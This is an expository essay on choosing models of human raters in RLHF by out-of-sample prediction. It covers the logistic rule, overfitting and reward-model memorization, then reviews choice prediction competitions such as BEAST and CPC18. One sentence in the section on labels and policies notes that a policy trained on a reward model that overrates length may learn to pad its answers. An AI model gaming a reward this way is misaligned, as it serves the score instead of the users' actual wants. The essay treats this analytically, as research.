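# Choosing among models of human raters by out-of-sample prediction

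## Human raters and the models used to read their labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare outputs, a program estimates from the comparisons how much people value each kind of output, and further training makes the valued kinds more common. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. The estimate depends on an assumption about how a person's likes and dislikes turn into recorded choices. Psychologists and economists who study decisions have proposed many such assumptions, and they can choose among them by checking how well each one predicts choices that were not used to fit it. The same check can be used for assumptions about the people whose judgments train AI systems.

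### From one comparison to a trained system

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagines two chatbot answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Answer A acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and choosing the one or two points that the audience should remember. Answer B bluntly tells the user to rehearse, sleep and quit worrying. A rater is a person who compares or scores outputs so that a system can learn from the judgments. If a rater reads both answers and picks A, the record of that judgment, "A over B", is a label.

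A single label does not show how much better A was, or whether the same rater would pick A again next week. To infer more from labels, developers assume a rater model, which is a rule for how likely each label is, given the reward of each output. A reward is a number for how good an outcome is. Nobody observes the true reward, the one that reflects what the person actually wants. Developers use the rater model to search for rewards that would have made the recorded labels likely. This search produces a reward model, a fitted function that scores any output, including outputs that no rater has read. In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot's policy, its rule for answering, toward answers that score well.

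*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 40 contractors as labelers. They ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts. The final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model replaced the raters in that stage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had raters compare video clips instead of text. The clips showed one to two seconds of simulated robots or Atari games, and the estimated reward was added up over each clip.

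Whose wants the true reward describes depends on the role that raters have. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact or about a community's standards, or hold some authority to decide as representatives of the public. A label that the designers would reject is an error if raters are extending the designers' judgment, but it may be a legitimate vote if raters have authority. Every rater model treats some of the variation among labels as noise, and how much of that variation actually is noise depends on which role the raters have.

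Some of the disagreement in human labels is noise, because raters don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when the original preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but this is the pattern we would expect if closer calls are less reliable. A rater model therefore has to give probabilities, and those probabilities should move toward one half as two answers become more nearly equal.

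### The logistic rule

The standard rater model does this with one formula. If the two answers have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that the rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and reinforcement learning researchers often call it the Boltzmann model. If the warm answer has a reward of 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%.

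To derive the formula, Lambert gives each answer a positive strength, sets A's chance of winning to its share of the combined strength, and then writes each strength as $e^r$. In the example, the strengths are 4.48 and 1.65, and 4.48 is 73% of their sum. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction, and the zero point can't be determined from labels. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a game.

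*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions that produces the formula. Each answer has a fixed value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. The formula holds exactly if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, one of several alternatives. In this account, each rater is perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. The three-day retest is evidence against this as a literal description, because the same people changed their choice about a third of the time. But Sun and colleagues note that the formula also follows from fixed values and randomness in the act of comparing.

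Few people defend the rule as a description of human psychology. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a local approximation to a complex process and adds that it "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". The rule is attractive because it is simple and makes fitting easy.

### Fitting rewards to labels

To fit a reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the labels least surprising. The usual measure of surprise is the log loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. For $N$ comparisons, with $p_i$ the predicted probability that the rater prefers A in comparison $i$, and $z_i$ equal to 1 if the rater did prefer A and 0 otherwise,

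$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[z_i \ln p_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives A a 73% chance scores 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. A model that gives each option a 50% chance always scores 0.69. Confident errors score much worse, with a model that gives A a 99% chance scoring 4.6 if the rater picks B.

If ten raters judged the same pair and seven chose A, the loss would be lowest at a reward difference of about 0.85, where the predicted probability of A is 70%. But a pair is rarely judged so many times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with a public ranking of chatbots that uses the same formula. The ranking covers 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot's score is based on thousands of comparisons. In reward modeling, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer,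 once. If each answer's reward can be chosen freely, the loss from that single label keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite gap is best. Choosing rewards this way also gives no score to new answers. The remedy is to make the reward a function of the answer's features, usually a numerical summary of the text, so that a label on one answer also affects the rewards of similar answers.

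### Two different things to choose

The process so far involves two choices that discussions of RLHF often conflate. One is the rater model, the rule that links reward to labels, and the other is the reward model, the particular function that assigns the scores. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses "preference model" for the rule, while Lambert at one point uses the same phrase for the fitted reward model.

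Most published comparisons are between scorers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a reward model built on a dozen features of the two answers correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not been trained on, while ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. This result can help in choosing a scorer, but it is not evidence for the logistic rule, because the study adopted that rule at the start and did not compare it with another.

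The choice of rule still affects the inferred rewards. Knox and colleagues observe that the log loss is "under-specified" until someone decides how reward determines the probability of a label. Christiano and colleagues modified the logistic rule by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious. Suppose 88% of raters prefer A to B. Under the plain logistic rule, the reward difference is 2.0. Under the modified rule, some of the votes for B are mistakes, so the difference is about 2.5. Both rules assign the same probability to the labels, but the modified rule implies a reward difference about a quarter larger.

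Economists faced this problem when studying how people choose between gambles. Their theories describe how much a person values a lottery, and a separate assumption, which some of them call an "error story", links those values to the person's choices. Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, had 100 Greek students choose between pairs of lotteries and dropped 16 who failed a comprehension check. They then fitted several combinations of value theory and error story to the same choices. The conclusions about how much risk the students would bear differed drastically across combinations, though classical expected utility theory was the least sensitive to the error story. An estimate of the students' risk preferences from any one combination therefore depends partly on the assumed error story.

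### Why a good fit can mislead

In *When a good fit can be bad*, the psychologists Pitt and Myung warn that a model can fit data well for reasons unrelated to how closely it resembles the process that produced the data. The obvious way to choose a rater model, which is to keep the one that fits the labels best, carries this risk.

In an invented example, raters compare a warm answer with a blunt one on ten questions and choose the warm answer eight times. One reward model has a single adjustable number, a bonus for warmth. The best-fitting bonus is 1.39, which gives the warm answer an 80% probability of being chosen on every question. A second reward model is flexible enough to store each question separately. It scores the winning answer to each question 4.6 points above the other, which gives the winner a 99% probability of being chosen. For a new question, it finds the most similar stored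 question and predicts the same result.

On ten new questions, the raters choose the warm answer seven times. Because it stored two earlier wins for the blunt answer, the memorizing model predicts the blunt answer twice. Both predictions are wrong, and it predicts the warm answer on all three questions where the raters chose the blunt one.

| Model | First ten labels | Next ten labels |
|---|---|---|
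| One number for warmth | 8 right, log loss 0.50 | 7 right, log loss 0.64 |
| Memorized labels | 10 right, log loss 0.01 | 5 right, log loss 2.31 |
| Coin toss | log loss 0.69 | log loss 0.69 |

The memorizing model looks nearly perfect on the first ten labels but does far worse than a coin flip on the next ten. It has overfit, meaning that it has adjusted to chance patterns in the data it was fitted to. Out-of-sample prediction guards against this by testing the model on data that played no part in fitting or choosing it.

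A model's fit drops more on new people when the real pattern is weak. Rocca and Yarkoni (2021), in *Putting Psychology to the Test*, reanalyzed two well-known effects from a large replication project and measured the share of variation that a model explained. For the effect of a suggested number on people's guesses at the height of Mount Everest, the share was 57% both on the data used for fitting and on new participants. For the effect of having paid for a ticket on people's willingness to sit through a football game in the cold, the share fell from 2% to minus 2%, which means the model predicted new participants' answers less accurately than guessing the average would have.

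Reward models are among the more flexible models of raters. In *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, the company's engineers found that a second pass over the same labels caused a "catastrophic collapse" in the reward model's performance, which they attributed to memorization. According to Lambert, one pass is the usual practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's team found that even one pass made the model overfit when they shuffled all the pairs together, because an answer ranked among nine appears in eight different pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt at once gave better predictions on held-out data. Their reward models were also slightly less accurate on new raters, at 69.6%, than on the raters who had supplied the training labels, at 72.4%.

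Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. The models predicted most pairs better when they had trained on them. In one dataset, where 21 different chatbots had written the answers, the models learned which chatbots tended to win. They also favored the longer answer on unseen pairs, and correctly predicted wins by the shorter answer mainly when they had trained on those pairs. The researchers note that these findings are associations and do not establish what happens inside the models.

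Rater models can also overfit, although they have far fewer parameters. Drichoutis and Lusk make this point about psychological alternatives to expected utility theory, which add parameters for how people misjudge small probabilities or treat losses differently from gains. Extra parameters can help a model fit existing data more closely, but a closer fit doesn't guarantee better predictions on other data.

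### Predicting labels and training policies

Decision researchers would have developers choose the rater model by testing how well each candidate predicts labels that weren't used to fit any of them, and they have run open competitions on that principle. The method can be applied to raters if someone specifies the candidate models, collects suitable labels and fixes the scoring in advance.

It is harder to tell whether the rater model that predicts labels best also yields the best policy. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to pick the best of several. If so, two rater models that produce the same ranking could serve equally well even if they disagree about the size of every gap between scores. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters too. OpenAI's team set the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so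 a gap of 2.5 influences the policy more than a gap of 2.0. Training also moves the policy toward high-scoring answers, which may be unlike any that raters compared. A reward model that overrates length can lose very little accuracy on test labels if the longer answer usually deserved to win, but the policy trained on it may still learn to pad its answers.

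## How choice prediction competitions work and what they found

The competitions began with choices between gambles, which are a lot like labels in that a person sees two options and picks one, and rival models give the probability of each pick. In 2008 the decision researchers Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth invited anyone with such a model to test it on choices that no entrant had seen. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules and results.

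### The 2008 competition

Every problem offered a choice between a sure payoff, M, and a gamble that paid a high amount H with probability p and a low amount L otherwise. A computer program drew the numbers at random. The probability p was below 10% in about a third of the problems and above 90% in another third. A third of the problems involved only gains, a third only losses, and the rest both. The program set M near the gamble's average payoff, so few problems had an obvious answer. Earlier research had concentrated on problems chosen because a theory failed on them. Drawing problems at random tests whether a model also works on problems that were not chosen for that reason.

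In March 2008, 20 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, made one choice in each of 60 problems. Each student received 40 shekels for coming, plus or minus the outcome of one choice picked at random at the end. On April 1 the organizers posted the problems on the web, along with the share of students who took each gamble. They also posted several baseline models, working programs that showed what an entry should look like and how well existing theories could predict choices.

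In May the organizers ran the test with 60 new problems from the same program and 20 new students from the same university. They did not look at the results until September 2, the day after the deadline. An entry was a computer program that took in the four numbers of a problem and returned the share of people expected to take the gamble. Entrants had to fix all of its parameters before they submitted it. The winner was the entry with the lowest mean squared distance (MSD),

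$$\text{MSD} = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}(q_j - \bar{x}_j)^2,$$

where $q_j$ is the predicted share for problem $j$ and $\bar{x}_j$ the share observed among the 20 students. The prize was co-authorship of the paper.

Eight entries competed on these described gambles. Another 15 went to two parallel contests in which students learned the payoffs by experience.

### Prospect theory with and without noise

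The baselines included two versions of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain why people depart from expected utility theory. In prospect theory, people judge payoffs as gains or losses, and each extra shekel matters less than the one before. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also give unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. For a gamble with two gains, the weighted value is

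$$W = \pi(p)\,H^{\alpha} + (1-\pi(p))\,L^{\alpha}, \qquad \pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, large gains are valued at less than their full amount, and when $\gamma$ is below 1, small probabilities get more weight than their actual size. Losses follow a similar formula, with a multiplier that makes them count more than gains of the same size.

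In the deterministic version, everyone takes the option with the higher weighted value. In the stochastic version, the higher value only makes an option more likely to win:

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(W_{\text{gamble}} - W_{\text{sure}})/D}}.$$

This is the logistic rule of the standard rater model with two additions. The number $\mu$ sets how sensitive people are to differences in value, and $D$ measures how far apart the two options' payoffs are. When the payoffs are far apart, the same difference in value has less effect on the choice.

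One test problem offered a choice between 5.2 shekels for sure and a gamble that paid 19.1 shekels with a 3% chance and 4.8 otherwise. The gamble's average payoff is 5.23, almost the same as the sure payment. The organizers' fitted parameters give the 3% chance a weight of about 8%, so the gamble's weighted value is 4.81, against 4.34 for the sure payment. The deterministic version therefore predicts that everyone will gamble. The stochastic version multiplies the gap of 0.47 by 2.15, divides it by a $D$ of 1.46, and predicts that 67% will gamble. Of the 20 students, 14 gambled, or 70%. The squared error is 0.09 for the deterministic prediction and about 0.001 for the stochastic one.

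The same thing happened across the whole test set:

| Model | Majority choice matched, test | MSD, estimation | MSD, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic prospect theory (baseline) | 95% | 0.0116 | 0.0102 |
| Haruvy's regression (winning entry) | 90% | 0.0099 | 0.0126 |
| Yechiam's variant of stochastic prospect theory | 91% | 0.0141 | 0.0133 |
| Ann and Picard's prospect theory with aspiration levels | 90% | 0.0088 | 0.0165 |
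| Deterministic prospect theory (baseline) | 93% | 0.0930 | 0.0837 |
| Priority heuristic, a rule of thumb (baseline) | 81% | 0.1158 | 0.1437 |

Deterministic prospect theory matched the majority choice in 93% of the test problems, more often than the winning entry did, but its squared distance was more than six times as large. The theory cannot distinguish problems where three quarters of people gamble from problems where everybody does. Accuracy, the usual score for reward models, has a similar weakness because it counts 51% and 99% predictions as equally correct.

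Ernan Haruvy's winning entry used little psychology. It summed the payoffs, the probability and the gamble's average payoff, each multiplied by a fitted weight, and converted the sum into a probability with the logistic curve. It beat the other entries but lost to the organizers' baseline, stochastic prospect theory. Erev and colleagues noted that Haruvy's predictions were too close to 50%, and suggested that dividing by $D$ may describe people's noise better than the plain logistic rule does. This weakly suggests that the standard rater model may need a similar correction, though the two models also differ in other ways.

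Ann and Picard's entry fit the estimation data best of the models in the table, but three others predicted the new problems better.

### How many people is a model worth?

It is hard to tell from an MSD of 0.0102 whether a model is good, so the organizers converted each score into an equivalent number of observations (ENO). A model's ENO is the number of people you would have to observe on a problem for their average to predict the next person as well as the model does.

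Suppose that a share $\theta$ of the population would take a gamble, and a model predicts $q$. The next person's choice counts as 1 for the gamble and 0 for the sure payment. The expected squared error of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2 + (q-\theta)^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \theta(1-\theta).$$

Even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error equal to the variance $\sigma^2$, because people differ. Someone with no model who has watched $n$ people and predicts their average has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. This equals the expected squared error of the model's prediction $q$ when $n = \sigma^2/(q-\theta)^2$.

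Nobody knows $\theta$, but the data supply estimates. Let $S^2$ be the estimated variance of individual choices, pooled over problems, and let MSE be the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and those individual choices. The difference between them estimates the average of $(q-\theta)^2$, so

$$\text{ENO} = \frac{S^2}{\text{MSE}-S^2}.$$

One more step connects this formula to the published scores, which measure distance from the average of 20 students. The squared distance from individual choices is the squared distance from their average plus the spread of the choices around that average. An unbiased variance estimate divides that spread by 19 instead of 20, which gives $\text{MSE} = \text{MSD} + \frac{19}{20}S^2$. Erev and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as 20/19, but most of the ENOs in their table follow only from 19/20. The formula then becomes

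$$\text{ENO} = \frac{S^2}{\text{MSD}-S^2/20}.$$

In the test data for described gambles, $S^2$ was 0.1636. Stochastic prospect theory gets an ENO of 81. Deterministic prospect theory gets 2.2, so three people's choices would predict the next person's better than that model would. Ann and Picard's entry gets about 20. The paper reports 56.36 for the winning entry, but the formula gives about 37 from that entry's MSD of 0.0126.

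The term $S^2/20$ is the noise floor, the lowest expected MSD that any model could reach. Even a model that predicted the true share for every problem would have an expected MSD of 0.0082, because 20 students are a small sample. About four fifths of stochastic prospect theory's error was therefore sampling noise. On the estimation data the floor was 0.0093, but Ann and Picard's entry had a fitted MSD of 0.0088. An error below the floor is a strong sign that some of the entry's nine parameters had fitted chance variation in the data.

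High ENOs are sensitive to small changes in MSD because the denominator is a small difference between two noisy numbers. If the MSD of stochastic prospect theory had been 0.001 higher, its ENO would have dropped from 81 to 54, so ENOs of 81 and 54 may reflect much the same accuracy.

People predicted others' choices poorly on this scale. The organizers asked 32 Harvard students to play the test problems for money, then predict how others had chosen, with a reward for accuracy. Their median ENO was 1.9. In 97% of the problems, their average guess was closer to 50% than the actual share of people who had gambled. For a problem on which 10% of people had gambled, the average guess was 34%.

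### A different model for a different kind of experience

In the two parallel contests, students faced the same problems but did not see the odds. In one, they drew as many cards as they liked from two decks on a screen before making a single choice that counted. In the other, they chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw what each press paid.

Of the students who read the odds, 70% chose the 3% chance of 19.1 shekels. Only 25% of those who sampled the decks chose it, and it made up 22% of the choices in the repeated version. Someone who draws ten cards from that gamble has a 74% chance of never seeing the big payoff. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read about it, but to act as if it were rarer than it is when they learn from experience.

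Models that predicted well in one contest did not predict well in the others. Stochastic prospect theory had an ENO of 81 for described gambles, but only 2.3 in the sampling contest and 2.2 in the repeated one. A program that always predicted 50% would have scored 5.4 and 6.8. The winner of the sampling contest averaged four different choice rules and reached an ENO of 26. A model of human memory won the repeated contest with 32.5, though a baseline reached 47.

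A model's win is therefore evidence about one kind of task. All three contests used the same payoffs and probabilities and differed only in how people learned about them. A rater who reads two finished answers and one who has used two assistants for a week may also differ in how they learned about their options, so a rater model that predicts one of them well would need a new test on the other.

### The 2015 competition and BEAST

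After 2008 a practitioner had one good model for described gambles and another for experienced ones, but no guidance for cases that involved both. Drivers whose cars record their driving, for example, are told what they can earn by driving safely and also see the results. Roth had joked about the general problem, saying that decision theorists should print a toll-free number so that readers could call and ask when a theory applies.

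In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017) looked for a single model to cover 14 known departures from choosing the higher average payoff. These include loss aversion and the Allais paradox, in which people accept a lower average payoff in return for certainty. The researchers reproduced the 14 effects with 30 hand-picked problems, then added 60 random ones to avoid a model that worked only on famous puzzles. Participants faced each problem 25 times. For the first five choices they saw only a description of the options, and after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. Entrants fitted their models to these 90 problems. The test used 60 new random problems and 160 students, and each entry had to predict the share choosing one of the options in each of five blocks of five choices.

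The organizers' baseline was BEAST, short for Best Estimate And Sampling Tools. In BEAST, a person prefers option A to option B if

$$[EV_A - EV_B] + [S_A - S_B] + e > 0.$$

The first bracket is the difference between the options' expected values (their average payoffs), with no distortion of values or probabilities. The second is the difference between the averages of the payoffs that the person imagines for each option. In the fitted model, the person imagines between one and three payoffs per option. The last term is random noise, which is zero when one option is plainly better.

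People imagine payoffs with four tools, which give different results for a choice between 1 shekel for sure and a 5% chance of 20 shekels. Both options are worth 1 shekel on average, so the difference between their averages is zero and the choice depends on the tools and noise. The unbiased tool draws from the real odds, so 95% of its draws from the gamble are 0. The equal-weighting tool treats 20 and 0 as equally likely, which makes the gamble look attractive. The pessimistic tool compares the worst outcomes, 1 and 0, and applies only if some gain is possible and the worst outcomes are not too similar. The sign tool draws from the real odds but counts every gain as equally large, which also favors the sure shekel. In the experiment, 39% of participants chose this gamble before feedback and 33% afterwards.

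Suppose a person chooses between 30 shekels for sure and a gamble with an even chance of winning 50 or losing 1. The gamble's expected value is 24.5, which favors the sure payment by 5.5. The person then imagines the gamble three times and gets 50, 50 and minus 1, an average of 33, which favors the gamble by 3. If random noise favors the gamble by another 2, the sure payment is still ahead by 0.5 (5.5 − 3 − 2), so the person takes it. With different draws, the same person might choose the gamble. A program simulates many such people and calculates the share who choose each option.

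In BEAST, feedback makes people less likely to use a biased tool. For one illustrative person in the paper, the chance falls from 75% at the start to 41% by the last choice. The unbiased tool is then used more often than not, and with only a few draws it usually misses rare events. BEAST can therefore produce both the overweighting of rare events when people choose from descriptions and the underweighting after experience, which had needed separate models in 2008.

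Of the 53 teams that registered, 25 submitted an entry. BEAST had an MSD of 0.0098 on the test problems and an ENO of 12.1. The winner, a version of BEAST with the added assumption that people dislike complicated gambles when the stakes vary widely, reached 0.0089 and 13.5. The 12 top-ranked entries were all variants of BEAST, and 12 entries were not significantly worse than the winner. Each person now contributed the average of five choices to each block. Such averages vary less than single choices, so fewer people are needed to match a model, and the low ENOs don't mean that models had become worse since 2008.

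The organizers also tested how much of BEAST's success came from the ideas behind it. They trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, on the 90 problems. It would have finished last when given only the numbers that define each problem, but it matched BEAST's error exactly when given 13 extra inputs based on those ideas. BEAST's particular formula seems to matter less than knowing which quantities influence people's choices.

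BEAST was much worse at describing individuals than group averages. Before feedback, participants repeated their previous choice 87% of the time, while BEAST predicted a rate below 65%. This error did not affect its score because the contest scored only group averages.

### The 2018 competition

For CPC18, the 2018 competition, the organizers combined the 150 earlier problems with 60 new ones for training and ran another 60 for the test. Both options could now have up to ten outcomes. *All raw data for CPC18* (Plonsky, Erev and Ert, 2019) makes public the complete record of 694,500 choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of 20 entries.

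| Entry or baseline | Approach | ENO |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Machine learning with psychological inputs and BEAST's predictions | 23.7 |
| Second place | Modified BEAST, no machine learning | 22.7 |
| Organizers' hybrid baseline | Random forest with the same inputs as the winner | 19.8 |
| Organizers' behavioral baseline | Modified BEAST | 18.5 |
| 16th place | No behavioral theory | 15.2 |

The winning team took the organizers' hybrid baseline and replaced its random forest with gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Fourteen entries, including the purely behavioral runner-up, were not significantly worse than the winner, so the contest did not establish that machine learning was needed. It better supports the claim that behavioral theory helps when data are limited, because the entry without behavioral theory was significantly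 worse than the winner. The training set had many thousands of choices but only 210 different problems, and a program without theory had to learn from those problems how people respond to payoffs and odds.

After the contest, Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on 48 test problems with known odds, using only the choices made before feedback. BEAST had an ENO of 15.2 and stochastic prospect theory had 7.2. Stochastic prospect theory had been the best model of 2008, but the version tested in 2018 used the plain logistic rule and did not divide by $D$, and the problems were more complicated. Some of the gap may therefore come from the noise rule or the choice of problems rather than from prospect theory's account of value.

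CPC18 had a second track that is closer to the position of a developer with a few labels from each rater. Entrants predicted how 30 particular people would choose in five problems each, using each person's 625 recorded choices in 25 other problems and other people's choices in the five target problems. None of the 12 entries beat a naive rule that predicted the average choice of those other people. The rule had a mean squared error of 0.09399, and the winning entry, which worked in nearly the same way, had 0.09405. This result is discouraging for attempts to fit a separate model to each rater, at least when many other people have judged the same pairs. Reward modeling data usually lacks those shared judgments, so the naive rule would rarely be available.

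### Why hold a competition, and how to judge one

Any research group could test several models on data it has set aside, but the organizers see two problems with this. Testing many random problems is expensive and makes for dull papers, so few people do it. Researchers are also more likely to finish a paper when their favorite model does well, which gives readers reason to distrust the result. In a competition, the organizers pay for the data and outside researchers submit the competing models. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Choice Prediction Competition* page describes the aim as models that predict behavior rather than merely describe it. Erev and colleagues complain that many studies use the word "prediction" for values fitted to data already in hand. Submitting a finished program also solves the problem Roth joked about, that people have to call a theory's author to find out what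 it predicts.

BEAST has many parts, and critics could easily call it contrived. Erev and colleagues reply that at least 25 teams tried to find a simpler model that predicted well, and failed. But 14 of the 25 entries started from BEAST, and most of those added something to it, which weakens this evidence. Teams whose simpler models did badly on the training problems may also have stayed out. The organizers acknowledge other limits, including that all their participants were Israeli students and that the contest identified features shared by the leading models more clearly than a single best model.

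In *How to Use a Multicriteria Comparison Procedure to Improve Modeling Competitions*, Harman, Yu and colleagues (2021), who had entered the 2015 contest, blame its rules for the lack of variety. Entries had to reproduce all 14 effects before they could compete, and the organizers had published a model that already did so, so the easy way to win was to adjust that model. At least two groups stayed out because their models could not reproduce every effect. Some of the effects were tiny. In the organizers' replication, splitting one prize into several slightly different ones raised the gamble's share of choices from 49.9% to 50.4%. A model that missed only that effect could still have contained a useful idea.

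One proposal is to rank entries on several criteria, such as prediction, the number of known effects reproduced, simplicity, and how realistic the model's mental steps are. An entry wins if, in a comparison with each other entry, it ranks higher on more criteria than it ranks lower. This is the Condorcet rule from voting theory, with criteria in place of voters. If no entry wins this way, each one gets points for its rank on every criterion, and the highest total wins. A criterion agreed in advance breaks any remaining tie.

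In one invented contest, the best predictor fails a yes-or-no criterion that the second-best predictor passes, and the two do equally well on the other three criteria. Neither beats the other, and both get 13 points. Prediction error then breaks the tie in favor of the best predictor.

The proposal would probably attract a wider range of models, and it would give organizers another way to choose when a dozen entries predict about equally well. But ranks ignore the size of a difference. An entry that predicts far better than its rivals but fails three of five criteria would lose to any entry that passes those three, however badly that entry predicts. Developers choosing a rater model also have three aims: accurate predictions of labels, a reward close to the true one, and a policy that serves people well. A vote among criteria would let success at two of these outweigh failure at the third,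 which would be a bad result if the policy were the failure.

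## Why large comparisons of choice models disagree

BEAST and models built on it did best at predicting choices between gambles in the 2015 and 2018 competitions. Teams entered three versions of prospect theory in 2015, and the best of them had nearly twice BEAST's error. But a version of prospect theory came first when He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 published models in *The wisdom of model crowds* (2022). They used 19 datasets with more than 1,800 problems, several times as many as the competitions had. Agassi and Plonsky reran this larger comparison in *Beyond analytic bounds* (2024) to find out why the results conflict.

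### Prospect theory against BEAST

He, Analytis and Bhatia fitted each model separately to each participant. They divided a participant's problems into ten parts, fitted the model to nine of them and predicted the choices in the tenth, repeating this until they had tested the model on every part. They scored each model by its mean squared error on single choices.

Agassi and Plonsky found serious faults in four of the datasets. In three, the problem numbers in the data files did not match those in the original experiment. In the fourth, participants had faced many of the problems twice, so the same problem could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Without these four, 15 datasets and 1,565 problems remained. Prospect theory still came first, so these faults don't explain the conflict.

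The 2022 comparison had covered only models with a convenient formula for the probability of each choice, so it also left out BEAST, which makes predictions by simulation. The usual methods for finding the best parameters need such a formula, so Agassi and Plonsky tried a grid of parameter values instead. BEAST did fairly well on problems that mixed gains and losses, but badly on problems with only gains.

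They then built a looser version called AdaBEAST. The original assumes that people use each of its three biased tools equally often, and it gives a fixed weight to the difference in expected value. AdaBEAST estimates how often people use each tool and drops the fixed weight. It came fifth on the mixed problems and tenth on the gains-only problems. Prospect theory's squared error was lower than AdaBEAST's by 0.0054 on the mixed problems, which is statistically significant, and by 0.0029 on the gains-only problems, which could be chance. Adding the missing kind of model therefore removes only part of the disagreement between the comparisons.

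All the top models in the 2022 comparison distorted both payoffs and probabilities, as prospect theory does, and He, Analytis and Bhatia concluded that these distortions were key to good prediction. AdaBEAST undercuts that conclusion because it ranks near the top without distorting either in that way.

The choice of problems mattered more. Most of the 15 datasets came from experiments with hand-crafted problems. Much of the original BEAST's poor performance came from experiments by Stewart and colleagues, who picked problems to show that the set of problems in a session can change how a person chooses. Only two datasets consisted entirely of randomly drawn problems, and AdaBEAST beat all 58 models on both. This is weaker evidence than a competition win, because one of the two datasets comes from the paper that introduced BEAST, Plonsky helped create BEAST, and AdaBEAST was new to this comparison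 rather than submitted in advance by its designers. But the result fits those of the competitions, which drew their test problems at random.

In the competitions, models also had to predict the choices of new people, while in the 2022 comparison they predicted new choices by people whose other choices they had already been fitted to. This difference can change the ranking. Suppose half of a population nearly always gambles and the other half nearly never does. A flexible model fitted to each person predicts a 90% chance of gambling for the first half and 10% for the second, while a rigid model predicts 50% for everyone. If people stick to their habits, the flexible model's squared error is 0.01 and the rigid model's is 0.25. But for a new person, the flexible model can only average its predictions for the people it was fitted to. That average is 50%, so both models have the same error.

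Agassi and Plonsky found something similar in the real data. When they predicted each person's choices by averaging a model's predictions for everyone else, BEAST and AdaBEAST both rose into the top three on mixed problems. They trailed prospect theory by 0.0014 and 0.0016, and neither difference was significant. On gains-only problems, salience theory, in which people pay most attention to payoffs that stand out, predicted best, but AdaBEAST was not significantly worse.

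Prospect theory is flexible enough to fit many different people, which helps when predicting more choices by the people it was fitted to, but helps less when predicting choices by new people. Agassi and Plonsky note that even the new people in their comparison took part in the same experiments as the people used for fitting, so the ranking of models could change again in a new experiment.

### When data replace theory

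BEAST's success in the competitions might also reflect the small amount of data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training a neural network first on BEAST's predictions and then on human choices. In the first stage, the network learned to reproduce BEAST's predictions of the share of people choosing each option in about 100,000 randomly generated problems. The second stage used the much smaller set of human choices and adjusted the network in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned from BEAST.

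On the 2015 competition's test problems, a network trained only on the human data had a mean squared error of 0.0739, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST and 0.0053 for the network with the head start. On the 2018 problems, the network with the head start had an error of 0.0048, and the winning entry had 0.0057. Both test sets were already public when the networks were tested, and Bourgin and colleagues warn that researchers tend to end up tuning their models to public test sets. They also showed that BEAST's error varied widely across random samples of 210 problems and became stable only in samples of several thousand.

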